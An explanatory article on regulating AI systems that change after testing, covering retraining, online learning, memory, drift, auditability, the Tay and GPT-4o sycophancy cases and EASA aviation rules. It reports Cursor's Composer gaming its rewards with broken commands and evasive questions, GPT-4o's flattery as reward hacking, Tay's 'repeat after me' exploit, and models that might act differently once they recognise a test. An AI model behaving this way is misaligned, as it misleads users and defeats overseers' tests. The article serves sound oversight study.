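# Governing AI systems that keep learning: limits, oversight and audit

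## What changes when an AI system keeps learning

The governance of learning AI systems covers the laws, company rules and technical checks that control how a system may change after testing. Most approval schemes, whether for aircraft, medical devices or lending software, are based on the assumption that the product people use is the same one that was tested. That assumption fails for a system that its maker retrains every month, or one that adjusts to its users, builds up a memory of past work or helps to write its own successor. Whoever is responsible for such a system has to decide which of these changes to permit and how anyone will later know what has changed.

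Most current AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (a scan, a loan application, a typed question) into an output. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the model, compares the outputs with the wanted answers and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. Developers keep some examples back as test data, because a model can do well on its training examples merely by fitting their quirks. For medical products, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises in its glossary of AI terms that test data should be independent of the training data. A saved set of parameters is a version of the model, and a test result applies to the version that was tested.

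A locked model is one whose parameters stay fixed from approval onward, so it does not learn in use. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm more strictly, as one that gives the same result every time it receives the same input. Language models rarely meet that standard, even when nobody changes them, because they choose words partly by chance. The probability of each possible answer does stay fixed in a frozen language model, as Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*.

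### Five ways a system changes after release

The FDA paper splits adaptation into two stages. The software first learns how to change its behaviour, and an update then puts the changed version into use. The changed version can be tested before release only if there is a gap between these stages, and the ways a system can change differ mainly in whether they leave that gap.

Retraining means training a model again on new data to make a new version. That version is finished before anyone uses it, so the developer has a chance to test it first. Its parameters differ from those tested earlier, so the old results apply only to the previous version, but the developer can run the same tests again. *Physical AI* (2026), on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, describes the usual process: find a weakness, collect relevant experience, update the model offline, test it on new and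 old tasks and against safety limits, and release it only if it meets criteria fixed beforehand. The old tasks are included because neural networks tend to overwrite earlier skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The cycle can be as short as five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, March 2026) describes how the company, which makes a coding tool, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the parameters of its Composer model, tests the result and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to game its rewards. The engineers had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid the penalty by issuing broken commands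 on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking users questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Monitoring revealed this second habit, which suggests that tests before each release do not replace watching the system in use.

A safety test passed by one version of a model also does not show that the next version is safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a proof and experiments to show that testing a model's visible answers cannot reliably establish whether it will still behave safely after an update.

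In online learning, a system's parameters change while it is in use, without a separate release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. Ordinarily, its developers would collect feedback for months, train a second version, evaluate it and release it. With online learning, the parameters shift whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, and by the sixth month users are working with a model that nobody has tested. This can go wrong even without an attacker. Programmers who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from user satisfaction may refuse less and less.

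A developer can still test the starting version. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that testing after every later change would be ideal but is infeasible when a general-purpose system adapts often and differently for each user. They propose running the system through long simulated histories before release, pausing its learning at intervals to measure it, and using the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a live system will change. They warn that this might fail because tiny differences between two histories could grow exponentially, as they do in weather, and because good outcomes on every simulated path cannot prove that no bad path exists.

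The largest models mostly don't face this problem yet. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe current language models as largely static and attribute this to catastrophic forgetting. They add that a model that did learn during use could lose its safety training in the same way.

Many assistants and many AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, with limited human direction) already use stored memory, keeping notes from one session to the next. The model's parameters remain the ones that were tested, but the text it receives along with the user's request changes. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, object to calling this learning. They argue that software merely pastes old text into the model's input. In their view, a law that treats the result as a system evolving by itself could require a new certificate for something that has not changed,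 while ignoring the developer's choices about what to store and retrieve. Pacchiardi and colleagues count it as learning because the same question now gets different answers depending on the user's history.

Osmond and Jego describe the mechanism correctly, and an inspector can use it to decide where to look. The second view is more useful for testing, though, because an evaluator who starts with an empty memory has not seen the behaviour that a year of notes produces. Before release, the developer can test the model and the rules for writing and retrieving notes, but not the notes themselves, because they do not exist yet.

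Changes to tools and instructions also leave the parameters unchanged. A provider can rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation, replace a safety filter, connect a new tool or route some requests to another model. The provider chooses when to make these changes, so it can test them first, but outsiders may never learn that a test was due. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) takes its name from changes that materially affect what users see but are not publicly disclosed. People other than the provider also add tools, sometimes with large effects. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. A developer cannot test every combination of model and tools before release.

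The remaining case is self-directed learning, in which the system itself chooses what to learn from, when to update or how to change itself. It may use any of the routes above, for instance by rewriting its own notes or selecting its own training examples. Almost anything about it can therefore come to differ from the tested version, including how it learns. Its choices also determine what it encounters next, and Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this feedback loop harder to forecast than learning from a steady stream of inputs. They warn that such a system might behave differently once it recognises a test. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post of August 2026, adds that an agent that reasons about its own objectives could revise them after release, when safety training is no longer the last thing to shape them. The same idea extends across generations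 of systems in recursive self-improvement, where AI improves AI systems, including its own successors, and each improvement speeds the next. Testing before release is possible here only if the builders hold back each proposed change until it has been tested.

When a change turns out badly, the usual remedy is rollback, withdrawing the update and restoring an earlier version. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that keep past versions of what they have learned and return to one when performance falls. Rollback is straightforward after retraining if the developer has kept the old version. After online learning, it is possible only if someone saved copies along the way, and restoring one discards everything learned since, good and bad. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, nobody can yet reliably remove a single harmful lesson from a model's parameters.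 Memory looks easier to fix, since an operator can correct or delete an entry without retraining, an advantage that *RADE* (2026) stresses. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that few studies deal with rollback or secure deletion, and that bad behaviour can persist long after the original entry is gone.

### Drift, or why a locked model can become unsafe

Even if a model is not updated, its performance can get worse because of drift, a change in the inputs it meets or in how those inputs relate to correct answers. In data drift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input still has the same correct answer. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and answers, so that an answer that was once correct becomes wrong. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts customers'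 preferences and loses accuracy as tastes change. If x is the input and y is the correct answer, data drift changes P(x), the frequency of each input, but not P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input. Concept drift changes P(y | x). Usage varies, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) calls both kinds "concept drift", with the first kind virtual and the second real.

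Suppose a lender uses a locked model to predict which borrowers will fall behind on their payments. In testing, its predictions are correct for 95% of salaried borrowers and 80% of self-employed ones. The lender then starts advertising to self-employed people, and they grow to half of its customers. Or the customers stay the same, but layoffs spread to jobs that used to be secure, and the model's predictions are now correct for only 85% of salaried borrowers.

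| Situation | Salaried: correct predictions | Self-employed: correct predictions | Correct in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the test | 855 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 935 |
| After data drift | 475 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 875 |
| After concept drift | 765 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 845 |

Errors rise from 65 to 125 in the first case and to 155 in the second, although the model's parameters have not changed. The lender can detect the first change immediately by counting its new customers, but can detect the second only when borrowers miss payments, perhaps a year later. In a model that reads medical scans, a similar rise in errors would mean more missed illnesses.

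Connor, Li and colleagues (2022), most of whom work at the FDA, measured something close to this on real data in *Adaptability of AI for safety evaluation in regulatory science*. Their model, which predicts from a drug's chemical structure whether it will injure the liver, was built with 753 drugs approved before 1997 and tested on 249 later ones, in five groups by year of approval. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about as good as guessing, the locked model scored 0.538 for drugs approved in 1999–2001 and 0.106 for those approved in 2008–2019. The decline was not steady, as the model scored 0.213 for 2002–2004 and 0.436 for 2005–2007, and with 44 to 61 drugs in a group, some of the movement may be chance. Retraining did not reliably improve the scores. Versions trained on additional drugs clearly beat the locked model in one of the five groups, and the locked model did best in two.

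An AI system therefore still needs monitoring when a rule forbids it to learn, and if retraining is allowed, the new version may not be better than the old one. Rolling back to an earlier version does not help against drift, because that version is even more out of date.

### Transparency, explainability and auditability

Rules for AI systems often require all three of these, but writers define them inconsistently. JD Supra, a legal trade publication, links transparency with understanding "what happened" in a system and explainability with "how" it reached a decision. A draft by NIST (2021), the US standards agency, bases transparency on whether a system's output is enough to judge compliance. A single refused loan can show how the three differ.

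Transparency concerns what the lender discloses about the model in general. The lender might publish a model card, a structured description of the model's purpose, the data that went into it and its test results. Anyone can read the card, and it contains nothing about any individual applicant.

Explainability is the degree to which a person can be given usable reasons for a system's output. For example, a lender's letter might tell an applicant that existing debts take up 45% of their income and that this counted most heavily against the application. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, points out in *What goes into an explanation?* that the detail needed depends on who receives the explanation. The lender's own credit analyst would want more detail than the letter contains.

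An AI system is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct which version produced an output, how that version came about and who approved it. For example, two years after a lender's model refuses an application, an inspector opens the lender's log and finds the application as the model received it, the version and settings in use at the time of the refusal, the score, the cut-off, the test results for that version and the name of the manager who released it. The inspector loads the saved version, enters the same data and gets the same refusal.

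A lender can have the first two without the third. If it overwrote the March version of its model in April, its model card may be accurate and its letter written in good faith, but nobody can show that the card describes the model that rejected the applicant. Online learning creates this problem unless the operator saves copies of the model or, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests, keeps detailed logs of what the model learned.

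Large AI companies are in a similar position to that lender, at least as far as the public can tell. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers of language models on their public documentation. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering a request was the one described in those results. One provider, DeepSeek, used a single model name for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A single rater did the scoring, although a co-author then audited the evidence. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports the same gap at all 13 of the developers and hosting companies it covers. Both studies rely on public documents, so a regulator with the power to demand internal logs might see more. Verification is technically feasible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version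 by a fingerprint computed from its contents, which lets an evaluator confirm later that nothing has changed.

### Three questions for every case

Regulators, companies and researchers have dealt with changing systems in very different ways, and three questions make their answers comparable.

1. **What learning is allowed?** The answer may be none, as with a locked model. It may be retraining within set limits, as under the predetermined change control plans that the FDA approves together with a medical device. Or it may extend to memory, online learning or changes the system makes to itself.
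2. **Who checks a change, and when?** The developer, an independent tester or a public authority may do it, before release or afterwards. Someone must also decide which changes are large enough to need a check, the purpose that "substantial modification" serves in EU law.
3. **What evidence must exist before use?** This includes test results tied to a particular version, the records an inspector would need, and the reasons that the people affected can expect to receive.

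## Tay and GPT-4o, two chatbots changed by their users' feedback

Microsoft and OpenAI needed no regulator's permission to change their chatbots, so they alone decided what the chatbots could learn from users and who would check the result. Microsoft's Tay learned from its public conversations with users and lasted 16 hours. OpenAI used people's ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. It tested the update in several ways before releasing it, but withdrew it within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter users, sometimes dangerously.

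### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the language of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft intended Tay to learn from the people who wrote to it. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

Some users set out to teach Tay abuse. The easiest method was the command "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever text came next. Outsiders do not know whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay picked it up from conversations. Tay also posted offensive material without the command. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered that the Holocaust was made up. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also describes Tay going from repeating users' words to writing hostile posts of its own. Microsoft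 had prepared safe answers for Tay to give on a few sensitive topics, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. But these covered only subjects that somebody had anticipated, and there was no review between a user's message and Tay's next post.

Microsoft's staff began deleting Tay's posts, and the company suspended the account after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Two days after the launch, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. It promised to bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March it accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay tweeted about drugs, got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second, and went offline for good.

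Microsoft blamed Tay's failure on malicious users, and there were many of them, but the attack was also a predictable result of letting a chatbot learn from anyone on Twitter. The GPT-4o update went wrong without any attack.

### How users' approval entered GPT-4o's training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each was a case of retraining, which went as follows:

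1. Engineers took a base model and trained it on good answers written by people or by other models.
2. They gave the model prompts and had it write responses.
3. Several reward signals scored each response. They covered correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users liked it, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.
4. An algorithm adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

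The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a click records only whether an answer pleased the user at that moment. A user who hears that a weak business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up and only discover the plan's flaws a year later.

How much this matters depends on the weight given to approval. Suppose training combines a quality score *q* and an approval score *u* into one reward, R = (1 − w)q + wu, where *w* is the weight on approval. For the business plan, a candid answer scores q = 0.8 and u = 0.4, and a flattering one scores q = 0.5 and u = 0.9. If w is 0.2, the candid answer gets a reward of 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58, so training favours the candid answer. If w is 0.5, the rewards are 0.60 and 0.70, so training favours the flattering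 one, as it does whenever w is above 0.375. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism matches OpenAI's diagnosis that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy here means pleasing or agreeing with users at the expense of honesty.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats this as reward hacking, in which a model exploits quirks in the people who judge it instead of giving better answers. Cursor's Composer did something similar when it avoided penalties by issuing broken commands.

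The thumbs data's share of the blame is less clear. OpenAI offered an "early assessment" that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but might have caused the problem in combination. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company's two accounts also differ on how new this use of thumbs ratings was, with the first describing the ratings as an ordinary part of training and the second as an additional signal. Willison (2025), a software developer, was surprised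 that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before, despite collecting it for a couple of years.

### What the tests showed and why OpenAI released the update

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, also generally looked good.

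None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. A test was feasible, since the rival company Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. The A/B test was a poor check on sycophancy because it counted thumbs ratings, which the new signal also rewarded, so a model trained to win approval should do well on it whether or not its answers are good for people.

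Expert testers talked to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some of them said that this model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that the team had found HH off, and they report that it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy.

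Both accounts agree on the decision itself. OpenAI had good numbers on one side and subjective objections on the other, and it went with the numbers. Willison considers this the biggest mistake of the episode. The update then lasted less than a week:

- **24–25 April 2025:** OpenAI released the update to all users. Its release note spoke of "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive.
- **26–27 April:** Complaints spread. A user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" heard that the idea had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports reassurance for people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. Late on Sunday the 27th, OpenAI rewrote the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
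- **28–29 April:** OpenAI restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **2 May:** Its second account called the release "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback, called GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had caused the problem. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

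The same investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot establish how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, and HH is unlikely to explain most of them because it was available for only a few days. But they show why returning to the previous version was not enough to settle whether ChatGPT was safe.

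### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's accounts list many promised changes. Much of the evidence on whether the company kept these promises comes from its *Model Release Notes*, which run to August 2026, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025.

| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Done for GPT-5, with published scores |
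| Let behaviour problems block a release, even when user trials look good | Unclear |
| Give more weight to expert testers | Unclear |
| In some cases, let volunteers try an "alpha" version first | The release notes mention no such trial |
| Announce even subtle updates | Largely kept, including for changes of tone |
| Explain each update's known limitations | Done for some releases in June 2025, but not for later personality updates |
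| Offer several default personalities | Done by October 2025 |

The promise to block releases is the most important and the hardest to check, because release notes list only what was released. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release, when automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. That is evidence of better monitoring, but the update had already reached users. In 2026 OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that could block GPT-6 Astra even from internal use. The evaluation concerned misaligned behaviour in general, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI would block a launch because a model's personality was too flattering.

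A company also can't announce a change it doesn't know it has made. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed in its release notes that it had unintentionally shortened one of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings in January.

OpenAI reported much less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. While training GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, the test result partly reflects how well the model learned to satisfy that grader. The figures from real conversations are stronger evidence, though OpenAI called them preliminary.

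OpenAI also extended its tests to users in distress. In October 2025 it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists a mental health test with simulated users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

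There is little sign that sycophancy has declined across the industry. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message was about a decision and indicated which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance showed no significant trend since 2024. This suggests that the publicity around GPT-4o did not change how models in general treat their users. The result is compatible with OpenAI's figures because the study pools many companies and looks only at first replies.

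*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, in longer conversations and found that they were often sycophantic by default. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the sycophancy in all eight but made them colder. In conversations designed to detect a lack of warmth, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.9% to 25.5%.

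A low sycophancy score can also be misleading. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measured how often six models changed a factual answer when either the user or a trustworthy source, such as a textbook, contradicted it. Models that changed their answers less often in response to users also tended to change them less often in response to good evidence. A company that tests only for sycophancy could therefore approve a model that scores well only because it rarely changes its answers.

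*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), however, recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many people complained that they had lost the rapport they had built up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also continued to use user preferences in training. GPT-5 launched with a router, which chooses the model that answers each request, and OpenAI trained the router continuously on data that included which responses people preferred.

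### Is human approval of each update enough?

Tay changed in public, and nobody approved what it learned. The GPT-4o update had human approval at every stage. Users rated the answers that shaped it, trial users preferred the result, and managers authorised the release. The update was still unsafe, so human approval of each update is not enough to keep a system safe.

Human approval might have stopped HH if the expert testers, who sensed the fault, had held a veto. This is a good argument for giving such testers more power, as OpenAI promised to do. But a veto works only if the testers recognise a problem and can explain why it matters. In August 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but admitted that it could not say exactly how the responses differed, so nobody could have given informed approval to the change.

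A different weakness of users' approval, which Conlon and Schwardmann also measured, is that it hardly fell when a chatbot's advice lost most of its influence. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, some with advice from a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot, though sycophantic, moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had no significant effect of this kind. Users did not reward the extra flattery, but they rated this version only 0.07 points lower for usefulness and were only 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again.

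Rare harms are even harder to see in an average rating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate, made after GPT-5's release, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 100,000 people, that would be 70 people. An update that raised the number by half would affect 35 more, too few to noticeably change the average rating even if all 35 disliked the update.

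Approval can be enough only if the people who give it have evidence about the harm in question, and someone must first think to look for that harm. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests", but also asks what such tests would have shown. Monitoring after release can catch some of what tests miss, provided that the company looks for more than complaints. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people delighted with ChatGPT, who wrote that it understood them as no person ever had.

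## Aviation approval of models that no longer learn

A machine-learning model installed in an aircraft becomes part of a design that needs official approval, so the manufacturer cannot replace it at will, as OpenAI could with ChatGPT's default model. In the EU, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grants that approval, and it currently does not let a model learn anything afterward. The manufacturer finishes training beforehand and applies for approval of one fixed version. If it later trains a better one, it has to show that the new version is safe too.

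Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) use the example of a camera system that detects other aircraft to work out how a regulator could come to trust a neural network. The report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, is joint work by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. The error rates and traffic figures given below for this detector are invented.

### What EASA has said about learning in operation

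The most explicit text is Concept Paper Issue 02, guidance that EASA published in March 2024. It covers only "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval". "Frozen" is EASA's word for a locked model. The applicant should also confirm that its system has no capability of online learning, and EASA will not accept systems with that capability "at this stage". Because this condition concerns the capability itself, a system with a learning function would probably fail even if the airline promised to leave the function switched off.

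EASA can make the contents of a concept paper binding on a particular applicant, even though the paper itself is not law. It did this for small aeroplanes with a special condition, an extra requirement for designs that existing rules do not fully cover. The condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper.

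In November 2025 EASA published a proposal for permanent rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. The proposal deals with AI that assists people or works alongside them, and a second proposal is to adapt the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's summary of the proposal does not mention any permission for models to learn in operation.

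Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed in June 2026. According to EASA's announcement (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and "advanced automation", where the human user may be far away or absent. Issue 02 excluded reinforcement learning and online learning in separate clauses, and the announcement lifts only the exclusion of reinforcement learning. A developer can complete reinforcement learning before approval, so adding it does not by itself permit a model to learn in flight. For example, a developer could train a collision-avoidance model on millions of simulated encounters, freeze it and then apply for approval.

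The addition therefore offers a new way to train a model before approval. Neither the announcement nor an overview that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities suggests that EASA will now accept learning in flight. The overview still describes Issue 03 as a proposal.

EASA also excludes frozen models from the most safety-critical functions. Aviation software is assigned an assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. Under Issue 02, EASA initially accepts no machine-learning component at level A or B, and accepts unsupervised learning only at level D. It cites limited operating experience as one reason and says it will revisit the restriction.

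### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers can normally trace each part of an aircraft's software back to a written requirement, but they cannot do this with a neural network because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "detect gliders". EASA replaces this tracing with learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model. The manufacturer carries out the checks and EASA examines the evidence.

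The manufacturer first declares the conditions in which the system will work. EASA calls these the operational domain, and calls the more detailed conditions for the machine-learning part the operational design domain. For the traffic detector, the operational domain might include altitude, weather and time of day. The operational design domain would add properties of the camera image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Some limits depend on others, so the detector might cope with haze at noon but not at sunset. The manufacturer may declare a narrower domain for the model than for the whole system, but the system must then stay safe when the model meets conditions outside its domain.

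These conditions determine what data the manufacturer needs. It must know where each image came from, who labelled it and how, and how it was processed, and it must be able to reproduce that processing. It must also check that the images cover the whole domain. EASA describes one method, which divides the domain into boxes and counts the examples in each. With five bands of altitude, four of sun height and three of visibility, the detector's domain has 60 boxes. If the box for high altitude, low sun and poor visibility contains only two images, the manufacturer can collect more or exclude those conditions from the domain. Nobody can list every possible background to an image, so counting cannot fully establish coverage, and EASA expects to rely heavily on expert judgement.

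The manufacturer then splits the images into three sets. It adjusts the model's parameters on the training set, compares candidate models on the validation set and reserves the test set for evaluating the chosen model. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data point with the other two. Ideally, it consists of real data, with synthetic images filling gaps such as conditions at the limits of what the aircraft can do.

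Before training starts, the manufacturer records the model's design, the learning algorithm, the target performance, and the computers and software it will use. It also confirms that the system cannot learn online. After training, it documents the results and gives evidence that it could repeat the process.

Verification of the trained model begins with the test set. The manufacturer checks that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not upset the output, and that the model copes with snow, fog, unfamiliar inputs and images designed to fool it. It must also put a number on how far performance in operation could differ from performance in development. If E_in is the error rate in development and E_out the error rate in operation, EASA wants a statement of this form:

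P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

In words, the gap is smaller than ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ. One classical formula, which EASA gives as an example, sets the limit at

ε = √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples and d measures how complex the type of model is. With a million images, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε comes to 0.23. A detector that missed 3% of aircraft in training could then miss 26% in flight without breaking the guarantee. Large neural networks usually do worse still, and EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose to be useful unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

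A large test set gives a better answer, because the limit no longer depends on the model's complexity. Suppose the detector misses 3% of the aircraft in 10,000 independently sampled test images. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true miss rate between 1.6% and 4.4% with at least 95% confidence.

This calculation is valid only if the developer settled on the model without using the test images, and only if the traffic in operation resembles the traffic in those images. The first condition is a reason to freeze the model, because the 3% applies only to the version tested. EASA warns that even before approval, correcting a model in response to its test results may mean the manufacturer needs a new test set. The second condition can fail even for a frozen model, because the traffic may drift away from what the test images show.

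The manufacturer next prepares the model for the aircraft's computer. It removes the parts needed only for training and turns the adjustable parameters into constants, so the installed model cannot learn. The conversion can introduce errors, for instance when the aircraft's computer stores numbers less precisely. The manufacturer therefore repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the installed version and tests it together with the real sensors. Cima and colleagues add ordinary software checks, such as whether the model answers quickly enough and fits in memory.

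Throughout, the manufacturer keeps the data sets, tools and model versions under configuration management, which means recording exactly which items make up each version and controlling changes to them. These records contain much of what an auditor would need to reconstruct how the approved version was developed.

### Watching the model in service

After approval, the system has to check in operation that its inputs stay within the declared domain and that its outputs and confidence stay within set limits. EASA also wants recordings. The airline uses them to check that its own operations are safe, and the manufacturer uses them to look for drift and other departures from expected behaviour, against thresholds it sets in advance. Accident investigators need enough data to reconstruct what the system received, what it produced and how the crew interacted with it. On an aircraft, that data must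 survive a crash.

Issue 02 also requires the manufacturer to identify who needs which explanations. A pilot with seconds to act may need only a mark on a display and an indication of confidence, while an engineer or investigator may want to know which features of the image led the network to its answer.

Monitoring a detector is harder than this suggests. Suppose electric aircraft with unfamiliar shapes come to make up 10% of the traffic, and the frozen model misses 40% of them while still missing 3% of the rest. Its overall miss rate rises to 6.7%, well above the 4.4% that the test seemed to rule out. The confidence score gives no warning about an aircraft that the model did not detect. The manufacturer would have to compare the detector's recordings with another source, such as the positions that many aircraft broadcast by radio.

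If monitoring reveals an unsafe condition, EASA can issue an airworthiness directive, an order that obliges operators to act. The directive might bar pilots from relying on the detector until a corrected version is ready.

### A retrained model is a change to the aircraft

To correct the detector, the manufacturer would collect images of the new aircraft and retrain the model on the ground. The retrained model counts as a change to an approved design. EU rules divide such changes into minor ones, which a suitably authorised design company can approve itself, and major ones, which generally need EASA's approval.

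Issue 02 sets out how much of the earlier evidence a manufacturer can reuse after four kinds of change to an approved model:

| Change | Data work | Training and tests of the trained model | Installation and tests on the aircraft's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same function in a new setting, such as another airport | Repeat | Keep the model design and training plan; repeat the tests | Mostly repeat |
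| New function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Newer version of the training software | Mostly reuse | Repeat | Repeat |
| New computer on the aircraft | Mostly reuse | Reuse | Repeat |

In all four cases, the manufacturer must also confirm at the end that its verification is complete.

None of the four quite describes routine retraining, in which a developer trains a model on newer data without changing its function. The closest guidance concerns transfer learning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a new or adapted task. For transfer learning, EASA applies all its objectives for training, testing the trained model and installation, and nearly all its objectives for data. The manufacturer would presumably have to do much the same work for the retrained detector, although it could reuse requirements that had not changed.

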